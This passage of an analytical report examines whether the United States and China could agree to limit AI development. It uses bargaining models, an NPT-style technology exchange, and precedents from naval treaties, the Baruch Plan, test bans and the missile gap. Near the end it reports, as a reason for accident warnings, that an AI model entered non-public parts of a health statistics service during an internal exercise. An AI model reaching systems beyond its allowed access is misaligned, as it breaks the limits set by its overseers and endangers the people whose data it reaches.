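If *s* is the American chance of winning under an agreement that avoids disaster, the agreement is worth 9.8*s* − 0.4 to the United States and 9.8(1 − *s*) − 0.4 to China. Washington should accept if *s* is at least 57 percent, and Beijing if it is at most 98 percent. An agreement that left the two sides even falls outside this range, but one that preserved the American advantage, with *s* at 80 percent, falls well inside it.

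The range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. If Washington thinks it would win 95 percent of the time, it needs *s* to be at least 71 percent. If Beijing thinks it has an even chance, it will accept an *s* of no more than 70 percent. No deal then satisfies both, even though they agree completely about the danger. This is a realistic worry, because American officials can point to China's weakness in chips and Chinese officials to the strength of its models. The Global Times article cites a gap of only 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models.

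### Plan A's enforced tie

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an agreement that would bring China close to the technological frontier. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique by the newsletter writer Friedman, China would get access to algorithms and its companies would have time to catch up. The AI Futures Project says that China is not an actor "in whom power would concentrate by default". If that is right, China should expect to come second in a race, and a tie that both sides could enforce would be much better for it than losing. The project thinks the Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how important superintelligence will be, and will change its position when it does.

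Friedman objects that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they can't make the terms acceptable. Plan A is a recommendation by people who individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

The objection is strong against a deal that ends in a tie, but it doesn't rule out every deal that leaves one side ahead without a decisive advantage. In the example above, Beijing should accept terms that leave it behind, since its alternative is to race from behind with a higher chance of disaster. It would be less willing to accept if it expected the United States to use its remaining lead to coerce China once the agreement ended. Any deal that leaves one side ahead has this commitment problem, and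 it gets worse the more a lead is worth.

Friedman also doubts that China's leaders are merely uninformed. They might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI from an international project that exposed their research, limited their military and weakened the Party. The scarcity of H200 orders fits his view, because Beijing has already accepted less computing power in return for independence. Plan A depends on this preference giving way once superintelligence is obviously close. It might, but seeing superintelligence so close could also persuade Washington that its lead was too valuable to share.

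Governments willing to make a deal might also struggle to carry it out. Friedman points out that China is good at directing companies but poor at opening itself to outside audits, while the United States has stronger legal institutions but less power to reorganize private laboratories quickly. An American president who wanted to share algorithms with China would face a Congress that is trying to tighten chip controls.

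### Technology in return for restraint

A country leading in AI could also offer its rival something in return for holding back. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar exchange for AI. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps carry out the NPT.

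In their model, a country that does research in a given round pays for it and may make a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Both countries benefit from what both know, while only the leader benefits from what it alone knows. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which rewards the country that makes it and harms the other from then on.

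Under the agreement, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either cheats, the agreement ends and both race. The leader becomes certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets tested technology without doing the research itself. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

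Paying a rival in money can be less stable than sharing technology. If the leader paid the laggard not to do research, the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing earlier. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may collapse before it begins. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids these problems by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. Renting China access to American models wouldn't do this, because the United States could cut off access and leave China no closer to building its own.

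#### When the exchange fails

Whether the exchange works depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. They call this the "Goldilocks effect". In other cases, where the everyday benefits of AI research are small, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a laggard with no hope of winning gives up.

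Higher stakes can make a deal more likely. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing the race from 4 to 1 for the second-place country in the same example, the laggard would accept the exchange at any gap, but the leader would no longer offer it. A leader that has little to fear from losing won't give up much to remove a competitor. In the RAND model, by contrast, a larger prize makes restraint harder. The results differ because the leader in Stafford and Trager's model doesn't restrain itself at all, but uses the exchange to get the laggard to hold back.

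That limits how much the exchange can reduce the risk of loss of control. The leader would feel less pressure to cut corners, but it would still be heading for transformative AI, and China would have agreed to come second. The leader would also keep its final discovery, so the laggard would lose its protection when it needed it most.

The exchange is worth less when the breakthrough is close. In the example, the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of rounds, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the last. On average, the leader makes ten discoveries over 25 rounds and hands over nine. If that chance were 50 percent, the leader would hand over only one on average. A Chinese government that believed AGI was a year or two away would have little reason to give up its research for benefits that would end so soon.

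In Stafford and Trager's model, an exchange can work without full inspection even when cheating is possible, but only for some values of the model's parameters. When the laggard can do research in secret, it still chooses not to in some cases, because the breakthrough is far off or the harm from accidents outweighs the chance of winning. When the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader has to share something on a fixed schedule, and the agreement can break down through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share.

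#### How far the nuclear precedent goes

The history of the NPT supports part of this account. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but countries without the bomb, several of them close to being able to build one, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Starting in 1967, the superpowers revised the text and added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Some historians doubt that the treaty was an exchange of this kind, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek the bomb. One of those studies also finds that joining the NPT makes a country less likely to seek it.

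The NPT is a much weaker precedent for the United States and China. It restrained other countries while the superpowers kept enlarging their own arsenals. China would be giving up its bid to lead in AI, a goal its leaders have had since 2017. As a great power, it also needs outside help less than most of the treaty's members did.

AI is also harder than nuclear technology to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A civilian reactor program needs further steps before it yields a bomb, and inspectors can look for them. A model good enough at programming to be worth sharing may also be good at finding security flaws, as Claude Mythos was. American negotiators might find little they could safely hand over beyond medical and scientific tools, methods for testing models and techniques for keeping them under control. Those could be worth having, but China may not consider them enough in return for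 leaving the race.

### Signs of willingness

An action shows that a government is willing to hold back only if a government that meant to keep racing would avoid it. A Chinese cap on training runs would prove nothing if it were set above what Chinese companies could manage with their present chips. An American promise to pause after reaching superintelligence would also prove nothing, because the United States could keep racing until then.

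Beijing could use its release reviews to hold back a leading model because of a dangerous ability, or turn Xue Lan's line on self-improvement into a rule that also covers models used internally. It could also give one official the authority to negotiate. American veterans of the 2024 talks complain that their Chinese counterparts kept to prepared scripts, and several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Party might be ready to create a "leading group" for AI, the kind of body it uses to centralize decisions.

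China may also be changing what it wants in return. It has often demanded looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI, but *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites a government adviser who said the recent success of Chinese models may have made that condition unnecessary. If Beijing agreed to detailed talks while the November chip rule stayed in force, that would be a good sign.

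Washington could say what danger would make it slow its own laboratories, for how long, and what it would need to see in China. Its officials wanted a joint working group with technical expertise and the power to negotiate before the September summit, a modest sign of interest. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments instead held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's news bulletin *Urgent* (2026), but neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had taken place.

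The most informative step would be for one government to name a limit and promise to observe it if the other did too. It would give up little if the other refused, and a refusal would be much better evidence than anything Bessent has cited. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs out on 10 January, so they have tariffs to settle there first.

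## What earlier arms races show

Governments seldom agree to limit their weapons across the board. Coe and Dalton (2023) find international efforts to do so in only two periods, between the world wars and at the beginning of the Cold War. Narrower limits have been more common, and a few lasted for decades.

### The naval holiday Germany refused

Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the program, wanted two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones, to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. The British thought losing command of the sea would mean losing any war. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, considers the race over almost as soon as it began, because Britain could pay for more ships. When Britain entered the First World War, it had 45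 modern capital ships built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, offered Germany a "naval holiday". If Germany skipped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip five. Britain would also build two ships for every one Germany added to its program. Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, by then proposing that Britain drop four ships and Germany two (Maurer 2014). The Kaiser had already replied that a holiday was possible only between allies. In February 1914 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he had received no official offer, and that Germany would reject one if it came.

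The naval holiday would hardly have changed the balance. With four fewer British ships and two fewer German ones, the totals would have been 41 and 24, giving Germany 59 percent of British strength instead of 58. But Tirpitz wanted 67 percent, and he would have had to give up that goal if a pause froze the ratio. German leaders also suspected a trick, and wanted a political understanding with Britain before they would discuss ships.

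Many in Britain disliked the idea too. Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought it highly dangerous to negotiate with "so unscrupulous an adversary". Other critics feared that repeating a rejected offer would persuade Germany that Britain was tiring of the race.

Historians disagree about whether Churchill's offer of a naval holiday was serious. Maurer thinks Churchill was trying to rescue German leaders from a trap of their own making, while Bönker dismisses the offer as propaganda. Each view has some evidence. In May 1914 Churchill told colleagues that he didn't expect an agreement, and he hoped a German refusal would help him defend naval spending at home. But he also drew up an agenda for talks that included mutual inspections, and Tirpitz worried that the German parliament might like the holiday.

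Bönker thinks the hostility the naval race created left less room for diplomacy, though he doesn't think the race caused the decision for war in 1914. In *England and the German Fleet*, from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) blamed British animosity and German diplomacy for the rising tension.

Churchill's offer resembles American proposals to slow AI while keeping the United States in front, and Chinese commentators react to those proposals much as the Germans reacted to his. Germany's unwillingness to stay in second place was a bigger obstacle in 1912 than verification. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so a naval deal would have needed very little inspection.

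### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, said that the delegates had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest of the nuclear industry.

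The American and Soviet proposals each asked the other country to expose itself first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process before giving up much. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and only then work out how to enforce it.

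The United States and the Soviet Union also argued over Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, since only a threat of war could have enforced the plan.

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from the autumn of 1946 in which he approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking one. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

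In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Moscow had identified inspection as the basic issue as early as June. In October a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Americans offered no concessions on the main plan either. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

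At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, but they also warn against drawing too much from a single case.

An American proposal that began with a survey of Chinese data centers and postponed American limits would repeat Baruch's mistake. Beijing has one less reason for suspicion than Moscow did, because the United States has no monopoly on advanced AI. But China would still have to reveal how far behind it was before getting anything in return.

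### Racing after the rival has stopped

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German program and assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that they did, but that while the Americans were moving from research to production, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

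By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. In November 1944, an Allied team found documents in Strasbourg that its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he pointed out that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. Wellerstein adds that even Goudsmit wanted confirmation at the time, and that Groves seems to have stayed unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

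Groves's standard of proof was almost impossible to meet. Suppose he initially put the chance of a serious German bomb project at 50 percent, and would relax only once it fell below 1 percent. A search that found nothing could satisfy him only if it had no more than about a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real project. Few intelligence services could guarantee that when searching for an enemy's secret project in wartime.

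The Manhattan Project's purpose was also changing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined to deter a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he remembers Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear that Germany wouldn't build a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Wellerstein describes him as the only scientist who left.

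Some of Rotblat's colleagues agreed that the original reason for building the bomb no longer applied, but stayed anyway. They most often said they wanted to find out whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

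If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China isn't racing to AGI, the Manhattan Project suggests that even good evidence of this might not slow the Americans down. By the time the evidence arrived, American companies would have other reasons to continue, including customers and investors. The comparison is limited because the United States was at war and Germany had no working bomb program, whereas China has some of the world's best AI models.

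### The missile gap

In early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The State Department's declassified copy of the forecast, *National Intelligence Estimate*, records that the Air Force's intelligence chief leaned toward the top of that range. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

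In September 1961, US intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers, to between 10 and 25, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department. A memo from the same month, also published by the State Department, says that guesses for mid-1961 had ranged from "a few" to 125. By 1963 the agencies believed the Soviets had deployed their first-generation missile on only four launchers, according to another State Department document.

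| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 |
| First half of 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| 1963, for the first-generation missile | 4 |

If those four were the only ones ready in mid-1961, the original forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies had assumed that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first missile, but Soviet leaders had mostly decided to wait for a better one. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. The agency was judging its own work, but Soviet boasting and an American election had also added to the alarm.

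The United States kept building after the supposed missile gap disappeared, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Its intelligence agencies, which had overestimated Soviet forces, then began to underestimate them. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because the agencies failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 launchers. The mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead may therefore have helped to put them ahead, though they might have built as many missiles anyway.

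Satellite photographs did much to correct the first mistake, because missile launchers are large and fixed in place. Estimates of how far China is behind in AI range from two to nine months, and photographs can't show which is right.

### Limits that held for a time

Governments have had more success with limits on particular weapons. These usually left something important out, and most of them eventually ended.

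| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers | Numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | No inspections | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Preparations for testing | Their own sensors | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
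| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests | Their own sensors | Still in force |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Bombers, and warheads per missile | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses | Offensive weapons | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
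| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Shorter-range weapons and stored warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

#### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into another battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, many of them still under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

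The resulting treaty gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but got 60, which American codebreakers knew it would accept because they had been reading its telegrams. Churchill had offered Germany only savings, but this treaty also gave Japan some security. Under Article XIX, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, so a smaller Japanese fleet would be safer close to home.

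The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty didn't limit how many smaller warships a country could build, so navies began competing in cruisers of 10,000 tons, the largest it allowed. A 1930 treaty closed this gap for the three largest navies. The 1922 treaty also let countries turn unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

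Some countries cheated as well. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found it was well over the limit. But Japan ended the treaty openly. Naval officers who had always resented the ratio gained influence in Tokyo, and the government gave the required two years' notice in December 1934.

The treaty therefore worked for 14 years on the ships it covered, but it pushed competition into other types of ship. A limit on the size of AI training runs could similarly push companies to use their spare computing power to run many copies of their existing models or to find better algorithms.

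#### Nuclear tests

Atmospheric nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout across borders, so each superpower's program harmed its own citizens as well as the other's. In the summer of 1958, American, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 land-based posts could monitor compliance with a test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while their diplomats negotiated a treaty.

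Negotiations stalled over underground tests, which can be hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. New American data suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about detecting them. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Moscow saw the visits as a cover for spying.

No treaty required the moratorium, which lasted nearly three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but it didn't do so then. The Soviet Union prepared in secret, announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and tested a bomb within days. That autumn it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Its preparations gave it a head start over the United States, which resumed testing underground in September.

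The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders, but early in 1963 they were still arguing about underground tests. The Soviets would accept two or three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. Ten days later the two governments agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks. The sequence resembles the graduated, reciprocal steps that the psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended the year before.

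The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests. This removed the dispute about inspections, because each country could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater with its own instruments. The exemption also meant that the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and France and China didn't sign. The treaty did greatly reduce fallout.

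The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may be the closest precedent for a limit on dangerous AI, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both exposed to the harm and banned only the tests they could verify. But they could stop testing in the atmosphere without giving up any bombs. An AI limit that required as little sacrifice, such as a ban on releasing certain models to the public, might leave the most worrying research untouched.

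#### Missiles and missile defenses

By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Leaders on both sides also worried that missile defenses would lead the other side to build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty therefore limited each country to two defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. An accompanying Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with more. The United States could accept this because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

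The agreements didn't limit warheads per missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The Soviet Union later also added warheads on a large scale. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the competition moved to what the negotiators had left out.

Both agreements relied on what their texts call "national technical means", mainly satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. American satellites exposed at least one violation when they found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, in a place where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade it. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989. The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew because he wanted defenses against smaller nuclear powers.

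American legislators hoped for more agreements. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's failure in 1946 as a lesson for the second round of talks. Later treaties cut arsenals and added inspections. New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty had already used its one permitted extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It ended because relations between the United States and Russia had collapsed, although its verification methods had worked for years.

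### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further than the limits on missiles. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. President Nixon had already renounced America's biological weapons in 1969. Washington could easily accept a total ban because Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them.

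Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines the ban largely by purpose. It forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so an inspector would have to judge what the anthrax was for. But the convention doesn't provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

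Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union had created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that did secret weapons work. The Soviet program as a whole grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the program only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

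Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The American program had ended, but the convention gave the Soviets no way to confirm it. A promise not to build dangerous AI would have the same weakness if nobody could inspect the laboratories, and the temptation to break it would be greater because leaders in the competing countries expect far more from AI than Nixon did from biological weapons.

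### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have studied whether arms races lead to war by collecting disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another, and comparing those that followed an arms race with those that didn't. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace identified races by fitting curves to the military spending of major powers, and found that disputes that followed a race escalated to war far more often. Paul Diehl couldn't reproduce this result in 1983. He objected that the method could count one country arming alone as a race, and that Wallace had counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries.

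Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested whether arms races are linked to war, using several measures of arms races and several sets of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every test, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. Miller (2025) reports these results and adds newer data, but warns against using his unfinished measure of military build-ups uncritically.

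| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars as those that didn't. Even so, roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war. Diehl also found that war was more likely after an arms race, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

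These figures don't show that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, call for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if bitter rivals were simply more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter rivals. Half follow an arms race, and 30 percent end in war whether or not there was a race. Another 300 disputes are between milder rivals. A tenth follow an arms race, and 5 percent end in war either way. War then follows 21 percent of the disputes with a race and 9 percent of those without. These rates almost exactly match the pattern in Miller's data, even though arms races have no effect on war in this example.

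Another problem is that the studies start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. That omission would make races look more dangerous than they are. Starting from disputes could also make races look too safe. If an arms race provoked many minor quarrels that ended peacefully, it would lower the share of disputes that became wars, even if it also raised the total number of wars.

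The evidence also comes largely from conventional weapons, and *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) notes that nearly all the earlier work concerned major powers. The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union ended without a war between them, but that is only one case. An arms race can reasonably be seen as a warning sign, but it is unknown how much of the danger would disappear if the rivals stopped arming and stayed just as hostile.

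### How AI differs

Governments ordered the battleships and missiles, so they could stop building them by canceling the orders. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies are developing AI and would probably keep advancing the science whatever governments did. A government can still bind companies by law. Private interests aren't new to arms control either, since German leaders worried that a naval holiday would put shipbuilders out of work. But AI companies now pay for most of the research and know more about it than the officials who would negotiate an agreement.

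A battleship has no civilian use, whereas people use the same AI model to write software and to find security flaws. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. That might be true of a secret government project, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to the public and use them to build the next ones. In this respect AI is more like biology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

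Cheating could also bring a larger advantage in an AI race. Stafford and Trager observe that when two fleets have a hundred ships each, one more makes little difference, and that a country gains little from being able to destroy its enemy twice. In a race to invent something, succeeding may be worth far more than nearly succeeding. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, whereas more warheads stopped being useful once each side could retaliate.

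AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. The test ban took almost five years to negotiate, and ChatGPT was less than five years old in December 2026. The Washington treaty could define a battleship by its tonnage and guns and remain useful for 14 years. But if better algorithms each year halved the computing power needed for a given ability, then after three years a fixed cap on computing power would permit systems that had once required eight times the cap. Scott adds in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race had milestones everyone could recognize, such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon. Without such milestones in AI, negotiators would find it hard to define what they were banning.

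Some differences between the AI race and earlier arms races favor an agreement. A government could lose control of its own AI, a danger that battleships did not pose, so it has a reason to want limits even if it doesn't trust its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less.

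The hardest difference to overcome may be that the AI race has no weapon that rivals can count. Battleships sat in harbors and missiles in silos, so even hostile governments could agree on roughly how many there were. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy in secret. Satellite photographs can show a data center, but not whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training the next one.

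## Why stopping halfway can be dangerous, and which first steps are safer

A loosely monitored limit on AI can leave a country that obeys it worse off than no limit would, because a rival can cheat and keep advancing. The harm depends on who was ahead when the limit began.

### Exposure during a pause

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States is six months ahead of China, both normally advance at the same speed, and both promise to stop. If either secretly continues at full speed, the other needs four months to find out. The pause is then safe only for the United States, which would still be two months ahead if China cheated, while China would fall ten months behind if the United States did.

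More generally, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* − *D* if the follower gains *D* months by cheating, and *L* + *D* if the leader does.

| What the cheater gains | American lead if China cheats | American lead if the United States cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, under thorough inspection | 5 months | 7 months |
| 4 months, under weak monitoring | 2 months | 10 months |
| 7 months, under weak monitoring and with a slow restart | None: China leads by 1 month | 13 months |

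If a nine-month lead would be decisive, only the weakly monitored pause could give America one. A race at equal speeds would keep China six months behind, and a thoroughly inspected pause would leave it at most seven months behind. Beijing could therefore reasonably prefer either of these to the weakly monitored pause.

The last row includes a slow restart because a paused laboratory may have moved its researchers to other projects and promised its chips to customers. If it needs three months to get them back, the cheater gains seven months in total, and the pause is no longer safe for the United States either.

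A party can gain some advantage from a pause without cheating. The Soviet Union used the nuclear test moratorium to prepare new tests, and a company could similarly use a pause that covered only training runs to buy chips and plan its next model.

A short pause limits the damage from cheating, because nobody can gain more time than the length of the pause plus any restart time. A two-month pause would therefore leave China about eight months behind even if the cheating were never detected. But two months isn't long for safety research, and three such pauses with undetected cheating in each would leave China a year behind.

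A pause that one side secretly breaks may also do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. A secret project can't invite outside evaluators, and its managers would hurry to finish before anyone noticed.

### The commitment problem

A government can exploit an agreement without cheating, by keeping to the terms until they have made it stronger and then leaving openly. In 1995 James Fearon listed this commitment problem among the reasons rational governments sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. A state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future power, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

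The same problem can keep a race going. Suppose the benefits of superintelligence are worth 100 in total, but racing wastes so much that the United States expects only 50 from a race and China expects 20. Both would do better if China stepped back while the United States built the system carefully and gave China 35 of the 100. But once the United States had a superintelligence, China might be able to get only 5, less than the 20 it expects from racing. China can foresee this, so it keeps racing. Perfect inspection wouldn't help, since nothing in this example is secret.

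Before China stepped back, Washington could solve the problem by giving it something worth at least 15 that it could keep afterward. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift so far and so fast that the state gaining power can't compensate its rival in time. This favors small steps that each change the balance only a little and let either government stop if the other takes advantage. Mazarr's proposal to make societies harder to knock out would also help, because a resilient country keeps some bargaining power even after it falls behind.

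### Warning each other

Governments can start with steps that would do them little harm if the other side did nothing in return, such as warning each other about accidents. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing might have taken the accident for American espionage. A prompt warning with technical details could prevent that mistake.

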